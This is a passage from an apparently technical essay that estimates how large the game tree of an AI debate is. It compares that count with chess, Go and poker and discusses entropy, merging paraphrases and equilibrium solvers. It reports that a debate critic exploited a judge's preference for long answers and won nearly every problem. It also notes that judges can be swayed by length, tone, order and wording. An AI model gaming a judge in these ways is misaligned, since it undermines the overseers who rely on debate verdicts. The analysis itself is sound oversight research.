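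## How many nodes and information sets does a text debate have?

Johanson's count for poker depends on rules that specify exactly which bets are legal, and a count of debates likewise needs rules that specify which texts are legal. *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (Aryan, 2025) provides such rules by defining a "verdict game", in which two players take turns adding to a conversation until a judge reaches a verdict or the turns run out.

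A verdict game has an alphabet, a maximum length for each utterance and a maximum number of stages. It starts from a text, which may be empty or contain the question under debate. In each stage, the first player and then the second adds a non-empty string of up to the maximum length. Markers show who wrote what. After each stage, a classifier acting as the judge takes the whole conversation as input and returns 0, 1 or "continue". The game ends at the first 0 or 1, or after the last stage. The payoffs depend on the classifier's final output and on the players' "types", meaning private information such as whether a suspect is guilty.

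One of Aryan's examples is a trial. The prosecution gets 1 for a guilty verdict and −1 otherwise, and the defence gets the opposite, so the trial is a zero-sum game, like debate. If the stages run out without a verdict, the defence wins, in keeping with the presumption of innocence.

A text debate is a verdict game whose alphabet is a tokenizer's vocabulary of V tokens. The maximum length is L tokens, and a debate of n statements has n/2 stages because both debaters speak in each one. The running example has V = 100,000, L = 100 and n = 10, and its classifier always returns "continue" until the fifth stage.

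Aryan notes that such a game is finite, so searching every line of play could in principle solve the trial, but that there are far too many possible utterances for this to work. He calls the number of options at each step "enormous" but gives no figure. The debate counts below are arithmetic from the definition, not published figures.

### From one utterance to the whole tree

A debater has V choices for each token, so there are V^L utterances of exactly L tokens. Debaters may stop early, so the total number of possible utterances is M = V + V^2 + ... + V^L. When V is 100,000, each length has 100,000 times as many utterances as the length before it, so lengths 1 to 99 together add only about 0.001% to the total. In the running example, M is very close to 100,000^100, or 10^500.

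Each of the n utterances can be any of these M strings, whatever came before it, so the tree has M^n leaves. Written as a power of ten, the number of complete debates is about

10^(n × L × log10(V)).

The last factor, log10(V), is the number of powers of ten each token contributes, which is 5 when V is 100,000. The running example therefore has 10^(10 × 100 × 5) = 10^5,000 complete debates. All ten utterances use their full 100 tokens in about 9,999 of every 10,000 debates.

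Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, estimate that a language game has 2^n possible sentences, where n, the length of the response, is in the hundreds or thousands. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 2^1661 different 100-token responses, which is on the same scale.

Letting the judge stop the debate early makes little difference to the total. Suppose the classifier reached a verdict in half of the remaining conversations after each of the first four stages. A sixteenth of all conversations would still reach the fifth stage, leaving about 6 × 10^4,998 complete debates. Counting the judge's votes as chance events would also add little. Kenton and colleagues take eight votes from their judge, so treating each tally as a separate outcome would split every leaf into nine, which adds less than one to the exponent.

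The tree also covers only one question. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims for their debaters. If the game began with a random draw from these pairs, the exponent would rise by two.

### What makes the exponent grow

Doubling either L or n doubles the exponent, which squares the number of debates from 10^5,000 to 10^10,000. Doubling V adds only log10(2), or about 0.3, to the exponent for each token. Over 1,000 tokens, this raises the exponent from 5,000 to 5,301, so the tree grows by a factor of 10^301. That factor is larger than the number of finished hands in no-limit poker, which is 1.26 × 10^165.

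The same formula gives Allis's figure of 10^123 for chess, using a game of 80 moves with 35 options at each move, so that each move adds about 1.54 to the exponent. If each token of the debate counts as a move, the running example is 12.5 times as long as Allis's chess game, and each move adds about 3.2 times as much to the exponent. The debate's exponent is therefore about 40 times as large, more because of the debate's length than the size of its vocabulary.

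Real tokenizers have close to the round number of 100,000 tokens. The one for OLMo 2, a language model with public training data, has 100,278, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2026). Its tokens averaged 4.79 characters in a large collection of web pages. At that rate, the 1,000 tokens of the running example are about 4,790 characters of English, so writing out the number of possible debates in full would take slightly more characters than writing out one debate.

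Experimenters often limit words rather than tokens. The table below assumes 1.3 tokens per word, which is a rough figure for English.

| Debate | V | L | n | Complete debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 10^5,000 |
| With the OLMo 2 vocabulary | 100,278 | 100 | 10 | 10^5,001 |
| With a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's | 50,000 | 100 | 10 | 10^4,699 |
| With a vocabulary the size of GPT-4o's | 200,000 | 100 | 10 | 10^5,301 |
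| With utterances twice as long | 100,000 | 200 | 10 | 10^10,000 |
| With twice as many utterances | 100,000 | 100 | 20 | 10^10,000 |
| Carro and colleagues, 100 words per turn | 100,000 | 130 | 6 | 10^3,900 |
| The same, with GPT-4o's vocabulary size | 200,000 | 130 | 6 | 10^4,135 |
| Kenton and colleagues, one critique of 150 words | 100,000 | 195 | 1 | 10^975 |
| The same, with a rebuttal of 150 words | 100,000 | 195 | 2 | 10^1,950 |

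The last two rows leave out the solution that opens each debate in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, because the solution has no word limit. A 1,000-token solution alone would have 10^5,000 possible versions, as many as the whole running example.

The word limits in these experiments are also less strict than L in the formula. Carro and colleagues only instructed their debaters to stay within 100 words. Kenton and colleagues subtracted reward in proportion to the excess length, which discouraged overlong critiques but still allowed them. They added the penalty because the judge favoured long answers. In early runs without a limit, the critic's output grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem. Since debaters could exceed the limits in both experiments, a strict count of everything they could have written would give larger numbers than those in the table.

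The count is larger if utterances are limited by characters instead of tokens. Scheibner and colleagues restrict their texts to a set of 93 distinct characters, including letters, digits, punctuation and spaces. In ordinary English, 100 tokens take up about 479 characters. There are roughly 10^943 possible 479-character strings from this set, compared with 10^500 strings of 100 tokens. Both limits allow similar amounts of English, but the character limit allows far more nonsense, because a random string of characters breaks into many more tokens than an English sentence of the same length. A limit of 100 tokens therefore rules out most of the 10^943 strings.

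Some moves add almost nothing to the tree. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem and a second decided whether to agree. Both then argued their positions in two simultaneous rounds. The decision to agree or disagree only doubles the number of possible debates, which adds 0.3 to the exponent, while four speeches of 100 tokens would add 2,000. In that experiment, removing the rebuttal speeches, which account for most of the branching, made no measurable difference to how well the judge recognised correct solutions.

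### How short a text is enough to match chess, poker or Go?

A single utterance can have as many possible versions as chess, Go or poker has positions or continuations. With a vocabulary of V = 100,000 tokens, there are exactly 10^120 possible 24-token utterances, which matches Shannon's estimate for the chess game tree. The number of possible utterances exceeds the number of information sets in no-limit poker at 33 tokens and the number of legal Go positions at 35.

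Shannon's number covers only chess games of typical length. Labelle's *The longest possible chess game* estimates how many games the rules allow in total. Since 2014, a game has ended automatically once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, so the number of possible games is finite. Labelle's simulation, which steered towards positions with many legal moves, gave a lower bound of about 10^29,241 games. His upper bound of 10^34,082 assumes that players cannot sustain an average of more than 84.3 legal moves per turn.

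| Benchmark | Size | Tokens needed | Approximate length in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal chess positions | 4.8 × 10^44 | 9 | 43 characters |
| Shannon's number | 10^120 | 24 | 115 characters |
| Information sets in no-limit poker | 6.38 × 10^161 | 33 | 158 characters |
| Finished hands in no-limit poker | 1.26 × 10^165 | 34 | 163 characters |
| Legal Go positions | 2.08 × 10^170 | 35 | 168 characters |
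| Go games of typical length (Allis) | 10^360 | 72 | 345 characters |
| "Normal" Go games, as given by Walraet | 10^800 | 160 | 766 characters |
| All legal chess games | 10^29,241 to 10^34,082 | 5,849 to 6,817 | 28,000 to 33,000 characters |

In Irving and colleagues' holiday debate, Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Her sentence has 53 characters, or about 11 tokens at the OLMo 2 rate. There are 10^55 possible 11-token strings, more than the number of legal chess positions. Nearly all of them are meaningless, but the rules of a verdict game allow them.

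The choice of tokenizer barely changes these lengths. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the thresholds for Shannon's number, poker's information sets and Go positions rise from 24, 33 and 35 tokens to 26, 35 and 37. With a vocabulary of 200,000, they fall to 23, 31 and 33.

The running example, at 1,000 tokens, has a far smaller game tree than chess if every legal chess game counts. A debate would need more than 10^104 tokens to match Walraet's lower bound of 10^(10^104.77) possible games of Go.

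### Information sets

With alternating turns, every decision node is its own information set, as in the toy debate. There is one before the first utterance, M before the second, M^2 before the third, and so on up to M^9 before the tenth. Each term is 10^500 times as large as the one before, so the total is very close to the last term, 10^4,500. Nearly all of them belong to Bob, who speaks last. Alice makes her final choice one utterance earlier, so she has about 10^4,000.

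With simultaneous turns, each debater has seen only eight utterances when choosing their last one, so each has about M^8, or 10^4,000, information sets. The two together have 2 × 10^4,000, while the number of possible transcripts stays at 10^5,000. The debates of Carro and colleagues have three simultaneous rounds and about 10^650 possible utterances per turn, which by the same reasoning gives about 2 × 10^2,600 information sets.

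These counts treat a whole utterance as one move. A language model writes one token at a time, so it would be just as reasonable to treat each token as a move. With alternating turns, 999 tokens come before the last one, which gives 100,000^999, or 10^4,995, information sets. That is 10^495 times the count for whole utterances, although the debate is the same.

The number of infoset-actions is nearly the same whether a move is an utterance or a token. When turns alternate, each infoset-action is one line between two nodes in the tree. Every node except the first has exactly one line leading to it, so there is one fewer infoset-action than there are nodes. The toy debate about the bridge has 16 leaves and 15 decision nodes, which makes 31 nodes and 30 infoset-actions. In the running example, nearly all the nodes are leaves, and the leaves are the same 10^5,000 finished debates for either kind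 of move, so there are about 10^5,000 infoset-actions in both cases.

| Running example | Information sets | Infoset-actions |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating turns, each utterance a move | 10^4,500 | 10^5,000 |
| Alternating turns, each token a move | 10^4,995 | 10^5,000 |
| Simultaneous turns, each utterance a move | 2 × 10^4,000 | 2 × 10^4,500 |
| Simultaneous turns, each token a move | 2 × 10^4,495 | 2 × 10^4,500 |

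A debate with simultaneous turns has fewer infoset-actions than one with sequential turns because a debater's last utterance cannot depend on the opponent's last utterance. A strategy for the simultaneous game therefore has no separate entries for the opponent's 10^500 possible last utterances.

No-limit poker averages only three infoset-actions per information set, whereas the running example with alternating turns averages 10^500 if utterances are moves and about 100,000 if tokens are. Comparing poker's 1.91 × 10^162 infoset-actions with the debate's 10^5,000 is therefore safer than comparing the numbers of information sets.

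### Private evidence and hidden reasoning

Aryan's types allow for private evidence. Suppose that, before the running example begins, each debater independently receives one of 1,000 documents and keeps it private. There are a million combinations of documents, so the number of complete debates rises to 10^5,006. Each debater knows only one of the two documents, so the number of information sets rises by a factor of 1,000, to 10^4,503 with alternating turns. Each information set then contains 1,000 nodes, one for each document the opponent may have received. Poker's hidden cards have the same effect, since the opponent can hold any of 990 hands on the river.

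The effect is much larger if the evidence can be any text. A private document of up to 1,000 tokens has about 10^5,000 possible versions, so giving one to each debater would triple the exponent of the tree's size.

Hiding evidence from the judge does not change the number of nodes or information sets, because the judge makes no moves in the tree and both debaters have the same information. Carro and colleagues describe earlier experiments of this kind, in which the debaters could read a source text and the judge could not.

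Hidden reasoning, like that used by the debaters in Kenton and colleagues' study, would enlarge the tree further. Suppose the running example allowed 1,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before each utterance. The full record would have 11,000 tokens, so there would be about 10^55,000 possible records. Before his last turn, Bob would know the 900 tokens of visible text and the 4,000 tokens of his own earlier reasoning, but not the 5,000 tokens of Alice's. He would have about 10^24,500 information sets at that point, each containing 10^25,000 nodes.

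A solver needs only the smaller tree of 10^5,000 debates, even if the models write ten times as much text in private. The judge and the opponent respond only to visible text, so Bob's private reasoning affects the result only by changing the probability of each utterance after a given transcript. If he has perfect recall, he can get the same result in the smaller game by choosing his utterances with the same probabilities, without the reasoning.

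### The number of strategies

With alternating turns, Bob has about 10^4,500 information sets and 10^500 possible utterances at each, so he has

(10^500)^(10^4,500) = 10^(5 × 10^4,502)

pure strategies. The number is doubly exponential, meaning that its exponent is itself exponential in the length of the debate. It has about 5 × 10^4,502 digits, and even that digit count takes 4,503 digits to write down. Alice has fewer information sets and about 10^(5 × 10^4,002) pure strategies. With simultaneous turns, both debaters have about as many as Alice.

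Reduced strategies, which omit replies to transcripts that a debater's own earlier choices rule out, are far fewer. Bob's strategy determines his own earlier utterances, so only Alice's five utterances can vary before his last reply. He needs a reply for each of the M^5, or 10^2,500, combinations of things she could have said. This leaves about 10^(5 × 10^2,502) reduced strategies, which is still doubly exponential.

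### Why a debate has as many positions as histories

Board-game solvers save much of their work by merging histories that lead to the same position. Debate histories cannot be merged this way if the judge reads the whole transcript, as Irving and colleagues' judge and Aryan's classifier both do, because the judgment may depend on any detail. For example, a debater could win on the last turn by pointing out that the opponent's second statement contradicts the fourth. Every different transcript is therefore a different position, so the running example has about 10^5,000 positions, one for each transcript.

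The one exception is that two strings of tokens can produce the same text, for example if the vocabulary contains "passport" as well as "pass" and "port". A judge who reads the text cannot tell the strings apart, so a solver could merge them. Defining histories as texts rather than strings of tokens removes the exception and somewhat reduces the number of histories.

Actual judges must give many transcripts the same verdict, because there are far fewer verdicts than transcripts. But two transcripts with the same verdict may get different verdicts after the same next utterance. A solver can safely merge them only if it knows that each continuation would lead to the same verdict for both, and the definition of a verdict game doesn't guarantee this.

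Suppose instead that the judge kept only a running score from 0 to 100, revised it after each utterance and forgot the text. Two debates with the same score after the same number of utterances would then be equivalent, so there would be at most 1,011 positions: the start, plus 101 possible scores after each of the ten utterances. A solver would still have to find out which scores a debater can reach from each position, and unless it knew more about the judge, it would have 10^500 utterances to try.

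### Chess, Go, poker and debate on the same measures

The table compares the running example with chess, Go and poker. The poker figures are for the version with $20,000 stacks and blinds of $50 and $100.

| What the number counts | Chess | Go, 19 × 19 | No-limit poker | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | 4.8 × 10^44 | 2.08 × 10^170 | fewer than 10^23 | 10^5,000 |
| Complete games of typical length | 10^120 to 10^123 | 10^360 to 10^800 | no estimate | 10^5,000 |
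| All complete games under the rules | 10^29,241 to 10^34,082 | 10^(10^104.77) to 10^(10^171) | 1.26 × 10^165 | 10^5,000 |
| Information sets, with each history separate | at least 10^29,238 | at least 10^(10^104.77) | 6.38 × 10^161 | 10^4,500 alternating, 2 × 10^4,000 simultaneous |
| Situations that a full strategy must cover | about 10^44 | about 10^170 | 6.38 × 10^161 | 10^4,500 alternating, 2 × 10^4,000 simultaneous |

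Chess and Go are games of perfect information, so strictly speaking, each unfinished history is its own information set. The chess figure in that row follows from Labelle's lower bound, since no chess position seems to have more than 218 legal moves. For chess and Go, the last row counts positions, because the board is usually enough to choose a move. This count does not account for the rules about repetition or the automatic draw after 75 moves.

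The order of the games depends on the row. The rules allow more complete games in the debate than in poker but fewer than in chess, and Go has the most. The debate has by far the most situations that a strategy must cover, at least 10^4,000 compared with about 10^170 for Go. The count for chess drops from at least 10^29,238 to about 10^44 between the last two rows because so many of its histories lead to the same positions, while the count for the debate stays the same.

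The totals for chess and Go also include games that nobody would play, which can last up to 17,697 single moves in chess and more than 10^104 moves in Go. The running example has a realistic length, since models already hold debates of several hundred tokens, but its total is unrealistic because almost none of the 10^5,000 transcripts would make sense to a reader.

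## How much smaller is the tree if only plausible or distinct text counts?

Many transcripts in the running example are meaningless, and a debater who wrote one would presumably lose, so it seems reasonable to leave them out of the count. We could count only text that a person or a language model is likely to write, or we could treat all wordings of the same argument as one move. Both methods make the tree much smaller, but they can also leave out moves that matter.

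### Entropy and the effective branching factor

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Entropy measures how uncertain the draw is. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the token drawn. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

The effective branching factor, B, is the exponential of the entropy of the token distribution. If k tokens are equally likely and no others are possible, the entropy is log k, so B is k. If the probabilities are uneven, B is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy.

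In the toy debate about the bridge, suppose each debater says "yes" with probability 0.9 whatever has come before. The entropy of each word is 0.325 nats, so B is e^0.325, or about 1.38. The entropies of successive words add, so the branching factors multiply, and the four-word debate has an effective size of 1.38^4, or about 3.7. The rules allow sixteen debates, but the one in which both debaters always say "yes" happens 66% of the time.

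A transcript of N tokens has about B^N likely versions, where log B is the average entropy per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) define B this way for language models in *LLM Probability Concentration*. They point out that trees of different shapes can have the same B. If all options are equally likely, B = 2 for both a tree with two options at each of two steps and a tree with four options at the first step and one at the second.

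### How predictable is text?

Yang, Li and Holtzman studied why chatbots give such similar answers each time. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models, which are trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In their main experiments, they ran Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on tasks such as exam questions, news articles and stories, and estimated each B from 50 sampled outputs.

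Alignment typically reduced B by a factor of two to five. The reduction was largest at the beginning of an output, where B could fall from 12 to 1.2. B usually declined as the output got longer, in both aligned and unaligned models.

The values also depend on the task. For story writing, Yang and colleagues found that one model's B fell from 4.05 in the base version to 2.35 after training on example answers and 2.17 after training on people's preferences between answers. For science and technology exam questions, B was between 1.23 and 1.35 for all six models they tested, including the base models. They used a lower sampling temperature for those questions, which makes likely tokens even more likely, so alignment alone does not explain the low values.

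Human writing is less predictable than most of these outputs. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that a Llama model assigned to each token in 925 stories people had posted on Reddit. The average negative log probability was 2.56 nats per token, which corresponds to a B of about 12.9. This is an upper bound for that kind of story, because a better predictor would assign the same text a higher probability. The values were lower for children's stories and higher for modern poetry.

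An older estimate by Shannon gives a similar result. He asked people to guess the next letter of a text and concluded that English carries about 1 bit of information per character. At that rate, the running example of about 4,790 characters would have 2^4,790, or about 10^1,442, likely transcripts, compared with 10^1,112 using Zhong and colleagues' figure.

| Source of the estimate | B | Likely versions of a 1,000-token debate |
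|---|---|---|
| Any token at any point | 100,000 | 10^5,000 |
| Human fiction | 12.9 | 10^1,112 |
| Base model, start of output | 12 | 10^1,079 |
| Story writing, before alignment | 4.05 | 10^607 |
| Story writing, after alignment | 2.17 | 10^336 |
| Exam questions, highest of six models | 1.35 | 10^130 |
| Exam questions, lowest of six models | 1.23 | 10^90 |
| Aligned model, start of output | 1.2 | 10^79 |

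None of these values comes from a debate. The totals in the last rows are also very sensitive to small errors in B. If B were 1.3 instead of 1.2, the total would be 10^114 instead of 10^79. Yang and colleagues say their values are lower bounds, because a limited sample misses rare outputs. They also warn against comparing B across model families, since a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces tends to give a smaller B per token even when the texts vary just as much.

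The table also uses the same B throughout the debate. Scheibner and colleagues tested whether B stays constant in human-written text by giving four language models increasingly long parts of a document and measuring how well they predicted what came next. On a large collection of web pages, the predictions were still improving slowly after about 10,000 characters, twice the length of the running example, and a growing share of tokens became almost certain. For poetry, however, predictability seemed to level off.

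Later utterances in a debate should therefore be somewhat more predictable than earlier ones, at least if debates resemble web pages. A value of B from the opening tokens, such as the 12 for base models, probably overestimates the total when applied to all 1,000 tokens. Zhong and colleagues' stories were about 100 to 2,500 tokens long, so their average already includes some of this effect.

### Sensible games of chess

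The lowest estimate for debate, 10^79, is smaller than Shannon's number for chess, 10^120. But the comparison is uneven because the debate estimate excludes nonsense, while Shannon's number includes senseless games.

The usual figure for the number of sensible chess games is 10^40. It comes from a video by the mathematician James Grime for the YouTube channel Numberphile, according to Tickle's *A Mathematical Explanation of the Number of Possible Chess Games*. Grime assumed about three sensible moves per turn in a game of 80 single moves. This gives 3^80, or about 10^38, so 10^40 rounds his rough estimate up considerably.

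A more careful count would measure how strong players spread their choices among the legal moves. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) does this for chess openings, using the probabilities that the program AlphaZero gives to each move. It converts the entropy of these probabilities into an average number of candidate moves, the same kind of measure as B. According to the paper, a top player realistically considers far fewer moves than the rules allow.

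If only sensible moves count in both games, a debate still has a larger tree than chess. Even with B = 1.2, the running example has about 10^39 times as many likely transcripts as chess has sensible games by Grime's estimate. With B = 12, the factor is more than 10^1,000.

### Unlikely moves still need an answer

An equilibrium strategy has to hold up against everything the opponent could do, including moves they rarely make. In the toy debate, Bob says "no" only one time in ten, which makes the effective tree smaller. But if Alice has no good reply to "no", Bob can start saying it every time.

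B describes what one model tends to write on one kind of task. The opponent may be a different model, and training changes what a model writes. If B had been measured before training, it would not have covered most of the extra text that Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to write.

The low B of aligned models also excludes much text that makes sense. Ordinary human fiction is readable and has about 10^1,112 likely versions at this length, while an aligned model with B = 1.2 has only 10^79. Most of the difference is coherent text that the model rarely writes. Excluding only gibberish therefore reduces the exponent from 5,000 to roughly 1,100. Reducing it further requires assuming that the opponent writes like the model or that the debate is about a more predictable subject.

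Yang and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example. If a model chooses between two near-synonyms with equal probability, B is 2 for that step, although the opponent has nothing extra to answer. If the model instead writes one token 99% of the time and another that takes the text in a completely different direction 1% of the time, B is only 1.06, although the opponent needs a reply to both.

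In their main measurements, the models could also choose only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability at each step. If the excluded tokens had a combined 5% chance at each step, a model free to use them would include at least one in over 99% of its 100-token utterances.

Yang and colleagues offer some evidence that the continuations a model avoids are often of lower quality. They took answers to exam questions, cut them off after 25 or 200 tokens, and had the model write a new ending. Accuracy fell sharply, especially for the later cut. This is a reason for a debater to stay close to its own likely text when it is trying to be correct, but it does not show which statements an opponent could use to win over a judge.

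Surprising statements can also make the tree wider. In another of their experiments, a model with a plan for a task, such as guiding a rescue drone through a building, received a message. B for the model's next output was higher when the message reported a disruption to the plan, such as smoke in the room, than when everything was going as expected. The effect was smaller in heavily aligned models and sometimes close to zero. An unexpected argument from an opponent might affect a debater the same way, in which case a B measured on routine text would be too low.

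### Counting arguments instead of wordings

Even with B = 1.2, a single 100-token utterance has about 83 million likely versions. Many of them must make the same point in slightly different words. A debate solver could treat paraphrases as one move, as poker programs usually do with bets of $500 and $501.

Suppose a debater chooses one of b distinct arguments at each turn. The running example has ten utterances, so there are b^10 complete debates. With b = 10, that is ten billion, few enough for a computer to go through one by one.

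Limit hold'em, which researchers had essentially solved by 2015, gives an idea of how large b could be. The fairest comparison is again between infoset-actions. Limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets after merging equivalent suits. On the river, six of the ten decision points allow three moves and the other four allow two, an average of 2.6, which gives about 3.6 × 10^13 infoset-actions for the game. A debate with alternating turns reaches this size when b is about 23.

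Research on summarising arguments suggests that many topics have fewer than 23 main points. Key point analysis groups arguments with much the same meaning and summarises each group in one short sentence, the key point. The benchmark in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (2026) has 15 sets of arguments on three debate topics. The average set has 39.3 arguments but only 8.3 key points, 4.2 for the motion and 4.1 against. On average, fewer than one argument per set fits no key point.

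If each side had four points and could repeat them, there would be 4^10 possible ten-turn debates, or about a million. If neither side could repeat a point, both would run out of points after four turns each. Those four rounds would allow only 4! × 4! = 576 debates, since each side could choose only the order of its points.

These lists are probably too short for a solver. In the original study, *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), the researchers wrote key points without looking at the arguments, and these key points covered 72.5% of them. The unmatched arguments tended to be shorter and of lower quality, but a debater needs only one strong argument that the solver has missed. Key points also describe the main reasons for and against a motion, whereas much of a debate consists of replies to what the opponent has just said.

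On Kialo, a website where users build debates together, each debate starts with a thesis, and users add claims that support or attack it or one another, forming a tree. *GraphNLI* (2022) used a snapshot of 1,560 such trees from January 2020. The median tree had 68 arguments, and some very large debates raised the mean to 204. If debaters could use any argument in the median tree at each of ten turns, there would be 68^10, or about 2 × 10^18, possible debates. With 204 arguments, there would be about 10^23.

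These totals include many debates that make little sense, because a reply often fits only the claim it answers. They also leave out arguments that didn't occur to users, few of whom followed one line of argument very far. According to *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021), the longest chains of claims on Kialo have an average length of 3.5. We cannot use data like these to determine how many good replies remain after nine turns on the same point.

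An utterance can also contain more than one argument. In *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?* (Lai, 2026), four AI models debated 71 motions from university competitions, with eight turns per debate. Another model extracted one to four arguments from each turn, though most turns were only five sentences long. If a debater can combine up to four arguments per turn, 4 available arguments allow 15 combinations and 68 allow 866,847.

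| Options at each turn | b | Complete debates |
|---|---|---|
| One of four key points | 4 | 10^6 |
| Any combination of four key points | 15 | 6 × 10^11 |
| Enough to match limit hold'em | 23 | 4 × 10^13 |
| One argument from the median Kialo tree | 68 | 2 × 10^18 |
| One argument from a Kialo tree of average size | 204 | 10^23 |
| Up to four arguments from the median tree | 866,847 | 2 × 10^59 |
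| Up to four arguments from a tree of average size | about 71 million | 3 × 10^78 |

All of these numbers are far below the 10^165 finished hands of no-limit poker, but they range from a tree that a laptop could search to one almost as large as the estimate for B = 1.2. Counting by argument therefore does not by itself make the tree small. Its size depends on how many arguments a debater can combine and how finely the solver distinguishes them.

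Lai also studied whether models run out of new arguments. He compared each argument with the most similar one from earlier turns and found that the similarity rose as debates went on. Some of this rise is automatic, because later turns have more earlier arguments to match, and the measure cannot distinguish a rebuttal from a repetition. When the instructions asked for at least one new argument, example or trade-off in each turn, the similarity fell, so the models had apparently not run out of things to say.

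Some debating systems already plan in terms of arguments. The debaters in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) keep a tree for each side, with that side's main claims at the top, the opponent's attacks below them, and the replies to those attacks below that. Before writing a rebuttal, they decide which disputes matter most and how many words to give each.

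### When can a solver merge paraphrases?

In practice, a solver may be able to merge two wordings even if they lead to slightly different verdicts. Suppose that changing the wording anywhere in a debate, without changing the arguments, never shifts a debater's chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points. A solver could then find an equilibrium of the small game of arguments and use it in the full game of texts. An opponent who exploited the wording could gain at most 4 points, up to 2 because the equilibrium may give the opponent a slightly lower chance of winning in the full game than in the small one, and up to 2 because the opponent's best deviation may give a slightly higher one.

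*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether paraphrasing affects how accurately AI judges find the step where a chain of reasoning went wrong. A different model paraphrased the reasoning at that step. Over 285 cases, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed from 61.1% to 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 58.6% to 58.9%, differences small enough to be due to chance. However, individual verdicts may still have changed, because accuracy stays the same if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Finding an error is also a different task from choosing between two debaters who both want to win.

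Judges seem to be more sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how often each of 25 AI judges gave the same verdict when a request was reworded and when it was repeated unchanged. Agreement was lower with rewording on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the most affected task and 0.057 on the next.

Elasky and colleagues found that the effect of changing a judge's instructions can depend on the judge. They removed instructions that told the judge to distrust the model defending its own solution and to work through an example before deciding. They measured the difference between judging a debate and judging after hearing from only one side. Removing the instructions changed this difference by 0.067 for a judge with 35 billion parameters, but by only 0.014 for one with 122 billion. They had chosen debates in which the judge's verdict had already flipped once, so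 the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

Neither result shows directly that paraphrasing an argument would change who wins, because the instructions stay fixed during a debate. But both show that a judge can respond to features of a text that should make no difference. Length is another such feature. If a judge favours long criticisms, as the one in Kenton and colleagues' experiments did, a solver could not merge the short and long versions of an argument.

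Tone and order may also matter. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) examined a system in which several AI judges discuss a case before giving a verdict. Based on individual cases, the paper suggests that a confident tone or clear structure can persuade the other judges to accept a weak argument, and that an argument can dominate the discussion because it came early. It did not measure how often this happens.

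If the order of arguments did not matter, a solver could merge many more debates. There are about 3 × 10^11 ways to choose ten of the 68 arguments in a median Kialo tree, compared with 2 × 10^18 ordered sequences of ten. But if early arguments carry extra weight, the solver has to keep these sequences separate.

The paraphrase test used ordinary rewordings and reported average results. An average effect close to zero does not rule out a few wordings with large effects, and a debater who wants to win would look for those. At B = 1.2, the debater has about 83 million likely versions of each utterance to choose from. The 2-point limit in the example above has to hold even for the version that moves the judge most.

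## What does "polynomial in the size of the tree" promise, and when does it stop helping?

The polynomial-time guarantee for two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall comes from a linear program whose size is proportional to the size of the game tree. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those unknowns, and it can be solved in polynomial time. Von Stengel (1999), in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*, credits the first proof to Romanovskii, who published it in 1962. English-speaking researchers overlooked it for decades. Koller and Megiddo found a polynomial-time algorithm in 1992, and von Stengel independently arrived at the linear-size program in 1996.

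The guarantee covers text debates, but the running example has 10^5,000 leaves, and an algorithm that visited each leaf only once would never finish.

### Weights instead of whole plans

If the debaters take turns, a solver can use backward induction instead of a linear program. It starts at the last utterance, where Bob picks any text that wins, then works out Alice's best choice one step earlier, and so on back to the start, visiting each node once. Backward induction fails when the debaters speak at the same time, because Alice's best word then depends on how likely Bob is to say each of his.

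In the simultaneous version of the toy debate about the bridge, where Alice wins if the two words of the second round match, she has 32 pure strategies. Von Stengel's method, the sequence form, replaces them with sequences, which are lists of Alice's own moves so far. She has 11 sequences: the empty one, one for each of her two possible first words, and eight that add a second word, two for each of her four information sets in the second round.

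Each sequence has a weight, which is the probability that Alice makes all of its moves if Bob's words give her the opportunity. Suppose she opens with "yes" 60% of the time and, when Bob has opened with "no", says "yes" again half the time. The sequence "yes" then has a weight of 0.6, and the longer one has a weight of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. At every information set, the weights of her continuations must sum to the weight of the sequence that led there, so her two continuations here have a combined weight of 0.6.

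The probability of a finished debate is Alice's weight for her part multiplied by Bob's weight for his. If Bob's weights are fixed, Alice's chance of winning is therefore a linear function of her weights, as a linear program requires. If the unknowns were the probabilities of single moves, the formula would multiply Alice's unknowns together and would no longer be linear.

Bob wants the weights that make Alice's best reply as weak as possible. Linear programming duality, a standard theorem, turns her best reply into ordinary conditions by adding one unknown for each of her information sets and one for the start. The program for the toy debate then has 17 unknowns, 17 conditions (besides the rule that weights cannot be negative) and 16 payoffs, one per leaf. A table of pure strategies would have 32 × 32 = 1,024 cells.

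The saving grows quickly with the size of the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 pure strategies. But in the running example with simultaneous turns, each debater still has about 10^4,500 sequences, and the program needs a payoff for each of the 10^5,000 transcripts.

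### Counterfactual regret minimization

Memory limits linear programming long before games reach that size. According to Bowling and colleagues, the efficient methods need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. In 2005, researchers used linear programming to solve Rhode Island hold'em, an artificial poker game with 3.94 million information sets.

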